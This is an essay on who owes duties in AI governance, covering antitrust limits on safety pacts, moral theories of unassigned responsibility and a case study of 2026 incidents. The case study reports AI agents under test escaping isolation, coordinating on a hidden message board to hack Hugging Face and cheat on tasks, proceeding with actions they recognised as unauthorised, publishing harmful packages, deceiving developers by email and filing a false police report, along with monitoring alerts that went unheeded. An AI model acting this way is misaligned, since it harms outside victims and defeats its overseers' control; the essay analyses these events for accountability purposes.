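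Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even where the law would allow it. The cooperation he has in mind ranges from testing one another's models and reporting accidents to an agreed pause when a model crosses a safety threshold. Developers also had less official guidance to rely on after December 2024, when, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies had not replaced them by the time of that article.

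Officials are nevertheless sceptical about an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Companies can also use the department's business review process to ask about a planned collaboration in advance. Under a 2014 federal policy statement, companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats, but the statement does not clearly cover an agreement on the pace of development.

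The companies disagree about how much of an obstacle the law is. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver for that (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Their proposal has reportedly gone into the annual defence bill, but it would not cover an agreed slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover such a slowdown.

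Competition law therefore gives a developer a fairly good excuse for not signing a pact to slow down, at least until it has asked for permission and received an answer. The excuse covers little else. A company does not need its competitors' agreement to delay its own model, admit evaluators or support a law that would bind it, and the officials' statements suggest that competition law lets it share most information about threats.

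Even if a pact to slow down were illegal, the developers could still make one and risk prosecution. If a joint pause were clearly the only way to prevent a disaster, cartel law alone would not seem to settle whether they should agree to it. But a company is a poor judge of whether a pause is that necessary, especially when the pact would also protect its profits, so it should ask a regulator while there is time. The regulator then has a duty to answer, because the companies cannot meet their own duty until it tells them what is legal.

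### States that will not slow down

Governments use the same excuse about one another. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that, after Amodei's essay, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the proposal as coming from a "Cold War playbook".

What one state can achieve alone depends on why the other is racing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players are a leader and a laggard, and there are four possible situations. In one, both sides pause, and in another, both race. In the third, called Trust, each side would like to pause but fears that the other will not. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the time to catch up.

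In the Trust situation, a state that lets the other side verify its restraint may get restraint in return. In Subversion, the same step helps the laggard. The article places Amodei's essay in the fourth situation because he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips does not have that effect. If the model is right, a leading state that wants others to show restraint too should share what it knows about accidents.

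Verifying that others comply is the harder problem. Amodei suggested a limit on how fast AI systems may improve their successors and compared it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. States can count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one running an existing model. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because other states could not then detect them from a distance. States might similarly begin with duties they can observe each other performing, such as reporting a serious accident, and leave limits on the pace of research for later.

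The United States and China have begun roughly there. In September 2026, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they committed to each other to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the first meeting was due by November. Neither state promised to restrain its developers, and, as with Kant's league of states, nothing compels either to keep talking. Shortly before a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two sides also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

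Each government may also lack the information it would need to send. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that the White House accord does not either. The main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies. Washington could require its developers to report accidents, and Beijing could assign one agency to collect such reports, even if the other government never used the channel.

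## Moral principles for assigning a duty that no one clearly holds

When a government orders developers to report accidents, it settles who must report them. Much of what people want from AI governance is not assigned to anyone in this way. If an AI system injures a passer-by, someone should pay for her treatment and someone should prevent the next injury, but the developer, the firm that built the product and the customer who used it can each say that the others are responsible.

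### Rights that nobody has to fulfil

In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that a right to receive something is empty until someone has an obligation to provide it. If a man has a right to food but nobody has the job of feeding him, he can go hungry without being able to name anyone who has wronged him. A right to be left alone, such as the right not to be assaulted, does not have this problem, because everyone can respect it by not assaulting him, and whoever does assault him has wronged him.

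Collins develops the challenge in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*. On her definition, a right is claimable only if one or more particular agents owe it to the holder to ensure that she gets what she has a right to. For a human right, Collins adds that the duty must not depend on any specific institution, and that the holder or her representative may enforce it. No agent can feed everybody, so no agent owes food to everybody. If each agent chooses whom to help, a person nobody chose cannot say that any one of them wronged her.

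Protection raises the same difficulty. Everyone can refrain from torture, but stopping a torturer takes effort and money, so it matters who has to do it. Every developer already has a duty not to injure anyone, but it is much less clear who must protect people from what others do with AI, or look after those who get hurt.

Some philosophers would say that humanity as a group owes these things. Collins objects that if some people did nothing and the goods did not arrive as a result, the hungry person would have to accuse everyone, including those who did more than their share. The hungry person also could not force "humanity" to do anything without first picking out particular people.

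A better reply to O'Neill is that when no one has been assigned a duty, the first duty is to assign it. Collins discusses health care in Gaza, where, when she was writing, Egypt and Israel controlled the borders that medical equipment had to cross. She argues that if no single agent can provide adequate care there, other agents have a duty to create one that can. Henry Shue's "Mediating Duties" (1988) makes a similar argument about institutions in general. Guaranteeing any right takes resources, and nobody can attend to the rights of billions of strangers. Institutions can do this work efficiently on behalf of the people who have the duties, so that nobody has to do it all the time. Where such institutions do not exist, people have a duty to build them.

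Someone must also have the duty to assign, but this need not lead to an infinite regress. Each agent can at least take a first step towards an assignment, as with Collins's duties to help form a group.

Collins accepts a drawback of this reply, which is that there is no human right to food or health care as such. People instead have a claim that every agent deliberate and act fairly in respecting, protecting and promoting their access to these goods. An injured passer-by could thus demand that a developer take her interests seriously when it decides what to do, but could not yet demand that it pay her hospital bill. She needs the bill paid this month, so those who could settle who pays may not delay as long as they like.

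### States and everyone else

The state is usually thought to be the right agent to assign a duty that no one clearly holds. O'Neill (2001), in *Agents of Justice*, examines the assumption that states are the primary agents of justice and all others are secondary. A primary agent can decide who has to do what and give others the powers they need to do it, while a secondary agent contributes mainly by complying. O'Neill thinks this division works badly where states are weak, because companies and voluntary organisations may then be able to do far more for justice than obey the law.

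A generally capable state can also be weak on one subject. It may, for example, tax an AI developer but employ no one who can interpret the developer's safety tests. By O'Neill's reasoning, the developer should then do more than the law requires. But the developer can only partly replace the state, because it cannot bind its competitors and the public did not choose it.

In *The agents of justice*, Hickey, Meijers and colleagues (2021) distinguish responsibility for justice from commitment to it. A government may be responsible for cutting emissions but not care about it, while the climate activist Greta Thunberg cares deeply even though cutting them may not be her responsibility. Charities that feed the poor often do the government's job. Commitment can turn into responsibility, though, when other people come to rely on it. Volunteers who start a public database of AI accidents are doing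 a favour, but if hospitals later use it to decide which products are safe, the volunteers may no longer be free to delete it without warning.

### David Miller's connections

David Miller thinks it intolerable to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it. As Thom Brooks explains, Miller concludes that some person or group must be responsible for relieving it, and offers a "connection theory" for identifying them by their links to the person in trouble. Collins (2016), in *Distributing states' duties*, describes six such links: causing the situation, being responsible for the outcome without necessarily being to blame, being to blame, being able to help, benefiting, and belonging to the same community.

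A natural starting point is to assign the duty to whoever caused the harm, because people should deal with the effects of what they do. But every accident has many causes, and even the electricity company helped to cause whatever an AI system did with its electricity. Responsibility for outcomes is narrower, and covers only effects that one can attribute to someone's agency. A careful inventor whose machine breaks someone's window may owe them a new window, although she is not to blame.

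Fault further narrows who should bear the duty. *Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros, 2020) describes as widespread the view that whether it is fair to make someone pay compensation depends on her responsibility for the harm. It seems unfair for a careful company to pay for harm caused by a careless one. But the injured person still needs treatment if the careless company is bankrupt or if everyone was careful.

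Assigning a duty by capacity selects someone who can help, which matters most when there is little time. As a general rule, though, it burdens capable people, who would have to fix problems that others caused. How much helping would burden them also matters, since a surgeon who can save a stranger may already have worked for twenty hours. Some philosophers therefore combine capacity with other grounds. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) argues that the world's affluent must act because the situation is unacceptable, they are able to help, and they have a special relationship to the situation.

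Someone who benefits from an arrangement can acquire a duty without having done anything wrong, since it seems wrong to keep the profits while others bear the burdens. The principle needs limits, because people often gain from misfortunes they had no part in. In Collins and Lawford-Smith's example, a coffee shop gains its rival's customers but owes the rival nothing.

Finally, membership in a community explains why people turn first to their family, neighbours or compatriots. But this principle does not help the people who most need someone to be assigned the duty, such as a person who is harmed by a foreign company's model and lives in a country without AI companies.

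Miller does not rank the six links. Dzah, in a thesis on the theory, reads him as giving them equal weight, but even equal weights do not settle a case in which one company is slightly at fault and another is very rich. Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that the theory may let states that caused suffering, and are to blame for it, escape the duty to relieve it. He adds that no international mechanism makes the responsible states act. Brooks's first objection is serious if there is only one duty to assign, but much weaker if one agent can have the duty to help now and another the duty to pay for the help later.

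### Goodin on dependence

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that if a person's interests are especially vulnerable to an agent's choices, that agent has a special responsibility to protect those interests, and the responsibility is stronger the more the choices affect her. He thinks this explains many duties that philosophers usually trace to promises or family ties, such as a parent's duty to a small child. On Goodin's view, when a person is vulnerable to what several agents do together, those agents must organise themselves and carry out a plan that protects her as well as they can. Organising is then the first step in meeting O'Neill's unassigned duty, and it falls to the agents on whom the person depends.

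The principle fits third parties well. A pedestrian cannot inspect a delivery robot's software or switch the robot off, so she depends entirely on those who can. But the principle may burden the wrong people. If one hospital always takes in the victims of a faulty product, future victims come to depend on that hospital, and it acquires a duty to them because it helped earlier ones. Goodin would also hold the manufacturer responsible, since its choices put those people at risk, but he does not say in general how to divide the work between the two.

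### Young on structural injustice

Sometimes no one is clearly to blame for a harm, and no one is the obvious person to protect others from it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political theorist Iris Marion Young discusses clothes made in sweatshops. Factory owners who break the law are to blame in the ordinary way, but shoppers, retailers and investors also keep the system going, mostly by doing things that everyone regards as acceptable. Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to such a system shares a responsibility to change it, which they can fulfil only by acting with others.

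What each should do depends on their power to influence the system, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to join with others who can act. Young argues that the garment workers also share the responsibility, because nobody has a stronger interest in change.

The hurry to release AI models is partly a problem of this kind. Customers switch to the newest assistant, engineers move to the company with the best results, and pension funds want growth. Few of them are doing anything wrong, but each makes it a little harder for a developer to wait. Under Young's model, these customers, engineers and funds should support common rules. The model offers little help in deciding who should pay for an injured pedestrian's operation.

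Young also thought it was usually inappropriate to blame people for their part in structural injustice. Martha Nussbaum replies in her foreword to the book that someone who has a responsibility and does nothing for years must eventually be guilty of something. Nussbaum seems right, because if neglecting a responsibility never justifies a complaint, the responsibility is hard to distinguish from a good cause that one may ignore.

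### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights turn some of these ideas into instructions for companies. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations. They give states a duty to protect people against abuse by companies, and companies a responsibility to respect human rights, which applies whether or not the state does its part. What a company should do depends on its connection to the harm:

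- A company that causes a harm should stop it or prevent it, and help to put it right.
- A company that contributes to a harm should end its contribution, use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to put things right.
- A company may do neither and still have a link to the harm through its products, services or business partners. It should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but need not provide the remedy itself.

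Leverage means the ability to change the wrongful conduct of whoever is causing the harm. A developer has leverage over a customer if it can rewrite the contract, withhold an upgrade or cut off access. A company that lacks leverage should try to gain it, perhaps by offering the other firm training or by working with that firm's other suppliers. If this fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether that would make matters worse for the people affected.

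A company has to help provide a remedy if it contributes to a harm, but not if it is only linked to it. Ruggie later described contributing and being linked as lying on a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how good its precautions were. So a developer may move from being linked to contributing without altering its product, if it gets forty reports of the same dangerous fault and changes nothing.

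The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses the same three categories in its 2018 guidance on due diligence. Due diligence here is a continuous process in which a company:

1. builds responsible conduct into its policies and management
2. looks for actual and possible harms in its operations and business relationships
3. stops, prevents or reduces them
4. checks whether its measures worked
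5. reports on what it did
6. helps to provide a remedy where appropriate

Under the guidance, a company counts as contributing to a harm only if it substantially caused, facilitated or incentivized another's harmful conduct. The guidance also states that a company's link to a harm does not shift responsibility away from whoever caused it. In 2023, the OECD updated its guidelines for multinational companies so that due diligence expressly covers the development, sale, licensing and use of technology, including AI. Governments that adopt the guidelines must set up an office to hear complaints about companies. The office can offer mediation but cannot order compensation.

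These standards are more useful than a general appeal to capacity or benefit because they specify what a company should do depending on how closely it is connected to the harm. They are less helpful in deciding who should act when the first company doesn't. If the firm that caused an injury disappears and the other firms are only linked to the injury, the Guiding Principles require none of them to pay the victim, who can then only hope for help from the state.

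### What 272 experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked people who work on AI risks who should deal with those risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Except on a question about their top concerns, members rated only the risks they said they had expertise in, so between 34 and 163 members rated each risk.

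The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, and seven kinds of actor. They rated each actor's responsibility for addressing each risk from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

| Actor | Responsibility, according to the panel |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | Median of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Median of 4 to 5 for most of the risks |
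| Users | At most moderate in the study's results, moderate to high in its discussion |
| Other affected people | Median of 2 to 3 for most of the risks |

The panel gave infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, comparatively little responsibility. It rated users and other affected people the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that in dangerous industries, the people most at risk normally depend on others to prevent harm. In aviation, for example, engineers and regulators have to prevent the crashes that kill passengers. But aviation also has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which have few equivalents in AI.

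Some experts disagreed in their written comments. One argued that users should bear more responsibility than general-purpose developers, comparing the developers to a knife maker who would sell only blunt knives if held responsible for stabbings. Another thought infrastructure providers were highly responsible for discrimination because they decide which bias-detection tools are available and at what price.

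The ratings are good evidence of what specialists expect from developers and governments. They are also some evidence about facts relevant to the moral principles, such as who can prevent a cyberattack. A developer that claims it could do nothing about a risk has to explain why so many people who study that risk disagree.

The survey ratings cannot show that anyone has a duty. The definition of responsibility combined how much an actor should take the lead, how able it is to help, and how much it causes the harm. A rating of 5 might therefore mean that a developer owes a great deal, or only that it is very capable. O'Neill's challenge is about this difference. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these questions, and that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data would not settle. The panel was also mostly from Europe and North America,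 and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about those risks more than most people do.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not determine who a developer has duties to, or which of two actors should act first when both score 5.

### An icy path

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model, and a building-services firm uses it to make an assistant that manages repairs and contracts for small landlords. One landlord tells the assistant to cut his winter costs, and it cancels the contract for salting the path in front of his building. The woman next door slips on the ice and breaks her hip.

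The developer had warned its customers that the model sometimes cancels things without asking. The firm read the warning but did not make the assistant ask for confirmation. The landlord never opened the weekly summary that mentioned the cancellation.

| | Developer | Building-services firm | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Made the model | Made the assistant | Gave the instruction |
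| Fault | Slight, because it gave a warning | Serious, because it ignored the warning | Some, because he ignored the summary |
| Capacity | Can improve the model and afford to pay | Can add a confirmation step | Can clear the ice today |
| Benefit | Earned fees from the firm | Earned fees from the landlord | Saved the price of the salt |
| Special tie to the woman | None | None | Neighbour |

Under all of the principles, each of the three has some responsibility, because each contributed and gained something. The principles differ on which of the three comes first, mostly because they are being applied to several duties at once.

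Clearing the path is urgent, so the duty should fall on someone able to do it, and the landlord has a shovel. If he is on holiday, the firm can restore the contract. Preventing the next accident falls first on the firm, which can add the confirmation step. If it refuses, the developer should use its leverage and, if necessary, end the firm's access to the model. The developer also has a duty of its own to work on the model's tendency to cancel things, because other firms use the same model.

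The woman can ask each of them to explain its own part, as Kiener's argument about the lorry driver suggests. She may never have heard of the developer or the firm, so the landlord should tell her who they are.

Compensation is harder. Suppose she loses £40,000, and a fair division by fault is £24,000 for the firm, £12,000 for the landlord and £4,000 for the developer, but the firm goes bankrupt and pays nothing. If the other two split its share in proportion to their own, the landlord pays another £18,000 and the developer another £6,000. The landlord, whose fault was failing to read an email, then pays £30,000 in total, which might ruin him.

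A fallback duty-bearer, which must act if the first bearer cannot or will not, or does not act in time, avoids this. Collins notes that the philosopher James Nickel uses institutions to appoint such back-ups for human rights. Her own work on how states should pass the costs of their duties on to citizens suggests how to choose one. She argues that the costs should follow the reason for the duty, and that when this leaves a shortfall, other reasons can determine who covers it. Here, the costs are first divided by fault. The developer can then be assigned the missing £24,000 on grounds of capacity and benefit, since it could have insisted that its customers carry insurance and it profited from the firm's business. If the developer cannot pay either, the state should, since the woman has the weakest reason to bear the loss.

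None of these philosophers proposes exactly this order, but it combines the strengths of each principle. Starting with fault is fair to the three parties, and adding a fallback is fair to the woman, for the same reason that an injured climber should not suffer because one of his rescuers walked off. The firm still owes the £24,000, so the developer may recover it if the firm ever has money again. If the debt were cancelled, careless firms would learn that someone richer always pays, and Brooks's objection would apply here too.

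The developer may object to becoming, to some extent, the insurer of every business that uses its model, but it can raise its prices, choose its customers more carefully or require proof of insurance. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download can do few of these things. It may not know that the firm exists, has no contract to change and may have earned nothing from it. This makes it a much less suitable fallback, and the state has to be ready to pay sooner. Whoever the fallback is, it needs to know that it has this role before the accident, while it can still ask for proof of insurance.

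## Who owed what in the AI agent breaches of 2026

Before developers release a model, they test how well it can attack computer systems, usually without some of the public version's safeguards. In several such tests in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of others who had no part in the testing. The cases involve developers, a testing firm, a state body and third parties. Some of these parties have published what they knew and when, so readers can check what the four positions imply about the cases.

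### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for ways to cheat on their tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents nevertheless used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another independent research group.

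OpenAI had some warning before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing, but the people leading that response did not realise a message board existed. The attack began within days.

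Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI made the connection four days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### The tests that Irregular ran

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations in six of those runs. At one organisation, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems then installed. The firm Irregular had provided the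 test environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open.

Irregular also worked for Anthropic's competitors. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but that does not show that a Google model broke into anything.

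| Party | What it controlled | When it found out | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model, the test and the monitoring | Early signs in late May, the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face and the public, by 21 July |
| Hugging Face | The servers under attack | In the week of 13 July | The public on 16 July, and law enforcement |
| Anthropic | The model, its instructions and the records | 23 and 24 July, for break-ins that began in April | Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, the public on 30 July |
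| Irregular | The test environment | 27 July at the latest, for Anthropic's cases | Would not tell reporters whether the flaw had affected other clients |

### A government institute as tester

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on one of its own tests in early August. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, invented people online, slipped harmful code into a real software project and tried to trick real developers by email. The institute had allowed internet access in the test.

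Unlike Anthropic and Irregular, the institute cannot say that it did not know about the open connection, so it had a stronger duty to limit what the model could do and to watch it closely. On Collins's account, this duty plausibly belongs to the institute itself. Anthropic supplied the model and may also have had a duty, but how much it owed depends on what the institute told it about the test.

Irregular argues, in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, that tests sometimes need some internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet too. That may justify connecting the test, but the software project's developers shouldn't have to bear the risk. The public benefits from knowing what a model can do, so the state should pay for any damage. The case also complicates the idea that the state should assign duties to companies and step in when they fail, because here someone has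 to supervise the state's own tester.

### Which people at OpenAI could have stopped it?

OpenAI seems to have met List's knowledge condition from late May, because one of its teams had seen the message board in use. But the people who led the response in July did not have that information, and the team that had it may have had no say over the later tests. OpenAI lacked a reliable way to pass warnings between groups of employees. This supports the view that the duty to prevent the attack belonged to the company, which could connect what its employees separately knew.

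An individualist would ask who was supposed to set up that connection. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. If the old rules left this unclear, an employee with doubts may not have known the decision was hers. Whoever left the job unassigned could then bear what Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility, like the programme chair who never assigned a reviewer.

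The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June are the clearest candidates for an individual failure. Axios reports that responders had traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network. But a fair judgement would depend on whether the staff knew what the other team had seen in May and had the authority to stop a test on suspicion. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, a future employee who let such a test continue would breach a fairly definite membership duty.

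OpenAI made other decisions above the level of any one shift. It already had a system that monitors what its models write as they reason, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had also set 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% were among those 198, so giving agents an acceptable way to stop might have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI made both findings in hindsight and about its own tools, so they are better evidence of what it could have done than of what it should have expected.

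Outsiders cannot easily check the account of the earlier warnings. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total, took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. Their investigation mostly left out May and June, and did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. Their findings are therefore strong evidence about the agents' conduct but weak evidence about who at OpenAI failed in a duty.

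### Did the agents have duties?

The agents looked a little like an organised group. Wijk and colleagues found that they divided up the work and had conventions for vetoing or pausing one another's actions. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. In an exchange that OpenAI published, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, raised an ethical concern, and asked the others to consent or veto. The proposal was rejected. Some agents declined to join the attack.

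The agents may not pass Collins's test for a collective, because their procedure left room for moral objections but was not very stable. Agents ignored one another's requests, and one that had recognised an action as unauthorised went ahead with it after another posted "GO". Erskine would also ask whether the agents could examine and revise the aims of their task, and the lengths they went to to pass a test are poor evidence that they could. Even if the swarm had been a moral agent, it could not have warned anyone or repaired anything after the tests ended. OpenAI has deactivated the model that drove the attack.

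How far the agents acted on their own is disputed. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has said the records show systems carrying out instructions. OpenAI describes its agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Ferguson's description fits Anthropic's tests better than the Hugging Face case. Anthropic had instructed its models to break into a target and told them that everything around them was a simulation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had tried to block its agents' internet access, and some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task.

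The disagreement matters for Matthias's responsibility gap, which is about control over a machine's particular act, but it matters less for the duty to prevent harm. Even if no one could have predicted the agents' next step, both companies chose to test a model's ability to attack computers without the usual safeguards, and each could have watched the tests more closely.

### A mistake that two companies made together

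The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular resembles Braham and van Hees's example of two friends who forget to say where they will meet. But neither friend could have made the missed meeting less likely, whereas each company could have found the open connection by itself, Irregular by checking the machines and Anthropic by reading the records during the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that measures on either side could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely.

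In this part of the case, each company had a full duty to make sure that the models could not attack strangers, and neither could satisfy it by assuming that the other had checked. There is therefore no need to suppose that they had an obligation they could only fulfil together. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible attitude to prevention because two companies that each did half the checking could leave the same hole.

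Other precautions required both companies. Anthropic's instructions did not limit where the models could look for their target. In one test, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website. Neither choice would have mattered much in a sealed environment, and someone who saw only the instructions or only the environment could easily have missed the danger. The companies therefore had to compare what they knew, as Collins's coordination duties and Schwenkenbecher's jointly held duties would both require.

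Irregular also had a duty to warn its other clients promptly once it had learned of the problem from one of them. Its spokesperson told The Record that the incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta came from the same problem. The three are competitors and do not normally see one another's test records, so Irregular, unlike its clients, was in a position to notice the pattern. Its public statements do not show whether it gave a prompt warning.

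### Warning those affected

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. They depended entirely on Anthropic and Irregular to find out, which on Goodin's principle gave both companies a strong duty to tell them. Anthropic calls its search of the records proactive, and it did start without waiting for a complaint. But it had held the records since April, so the search was closer to performing a duty late than to doing a favour. Arguably, nobody had much reason to look for such break-ins before OpenAI reported its own. That helps to excuse the delay, though less so for a company that had deliberately switched off its usual monitoring.

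Anthropic identified all three cases by Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday. Though short compared with three months, a weekend's delay is long for a firm whose passwords have leaked. Anthropic also describes how a security company's system installed the harmful package and lost credentials as a result. It informed the public registry where the model had published the package. The bigger question is whether it contacted the owners of the other 14 systems, which it does not report doing.

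Victims can have duties to warn too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The company owed them this warning because they relied on its servers, regardless of who had attacked those servers. OpenAI owed warnings to others besides Hugging Face, since its agents had also used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI (2026) wrote in late July that it would continue to notify the service owners directly.

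Irregular disclosed the least. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives no total number of cases, and The Record notes that the firm used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead. A testing firm may owe its clients confidentiality, which could explain why Irregular won't name them. It is harder to see how giving a total would breach that confidentiality, and outsiders need one to judge whether the problem was larger than three developers have admitted.

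Some warnings came months after the event. An agent entered an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the government received the report in September. In the autumn, Anthropic disclosed that in July one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). A company cannot report what it has not discovered, so a long gap does not by itself prove a failure to warn, though the company may have failed to look. Judging either failure requires the date the company found out, which usually only the company can supply.

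In the United States, a government task force that Ferguson co-chairs has since ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. This partly meets O'Neill's demand that someone have a definite obligation. But reporting to the government does not guarantee that a small firm will hear that an agent has copied its database, so the duty to tell the victim remains.

### Repairs and compensation

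The companies mostly fixed what they controlled. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its systems and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI told a software maker about weaknesses in its product, isolated its own tests more strictly, and now requires that models' reasoning be monitored in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor, and plans to restore it only when it has a better way to contain them.

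OpenAI also gave Hugging Face's security team access to its models for defensive work. During the attack, Hugging Face's staff had tried to analyse the intruders' commands with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff had to use a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Developers that build such safeguards arguably owe defenders a way to get legitimate requests past them, set up before an emergency. No single victim can arrange this during an attack, and until July it was not obvious who was responsible for arranging it.

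OpenAI's statements of July and August describe technical help for Hugging Face but no payment. The Record asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Irregular whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, and none answered. If the party at fault should pay first, OpenAI should pay for the outside specialists Hugging Face hired. In Anthropic's cases, how it and Irregular should split the costs depends on which of them misunderstood the other about the internet connection, and Anthropic does not say which did.

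Anthropic describes its review as part of a "blameless" culture, which looks for weak procedures rather than culprits. This is a good way to prevent the next accident, because employees are more likely to report mistakes when they do not expect punishment. But it can leave the victims with less than they are owed. On Kiener's account of the lorry driver, they may ask what precautions the people responsible took, even if nobody deserves blame. A company can answer without naming a junior engineer, but it has to describe its decisions in enough detail for the victims to assess them.

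### Who investigates?

At first nobody had a clear duty to investigate these cases independently. METR and Redwood did part of the work at OpenAI's invitation and accepted its limits on scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for deeper investigations into causes, which would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The developer decides whether it happens as long as investigators need an invitation.

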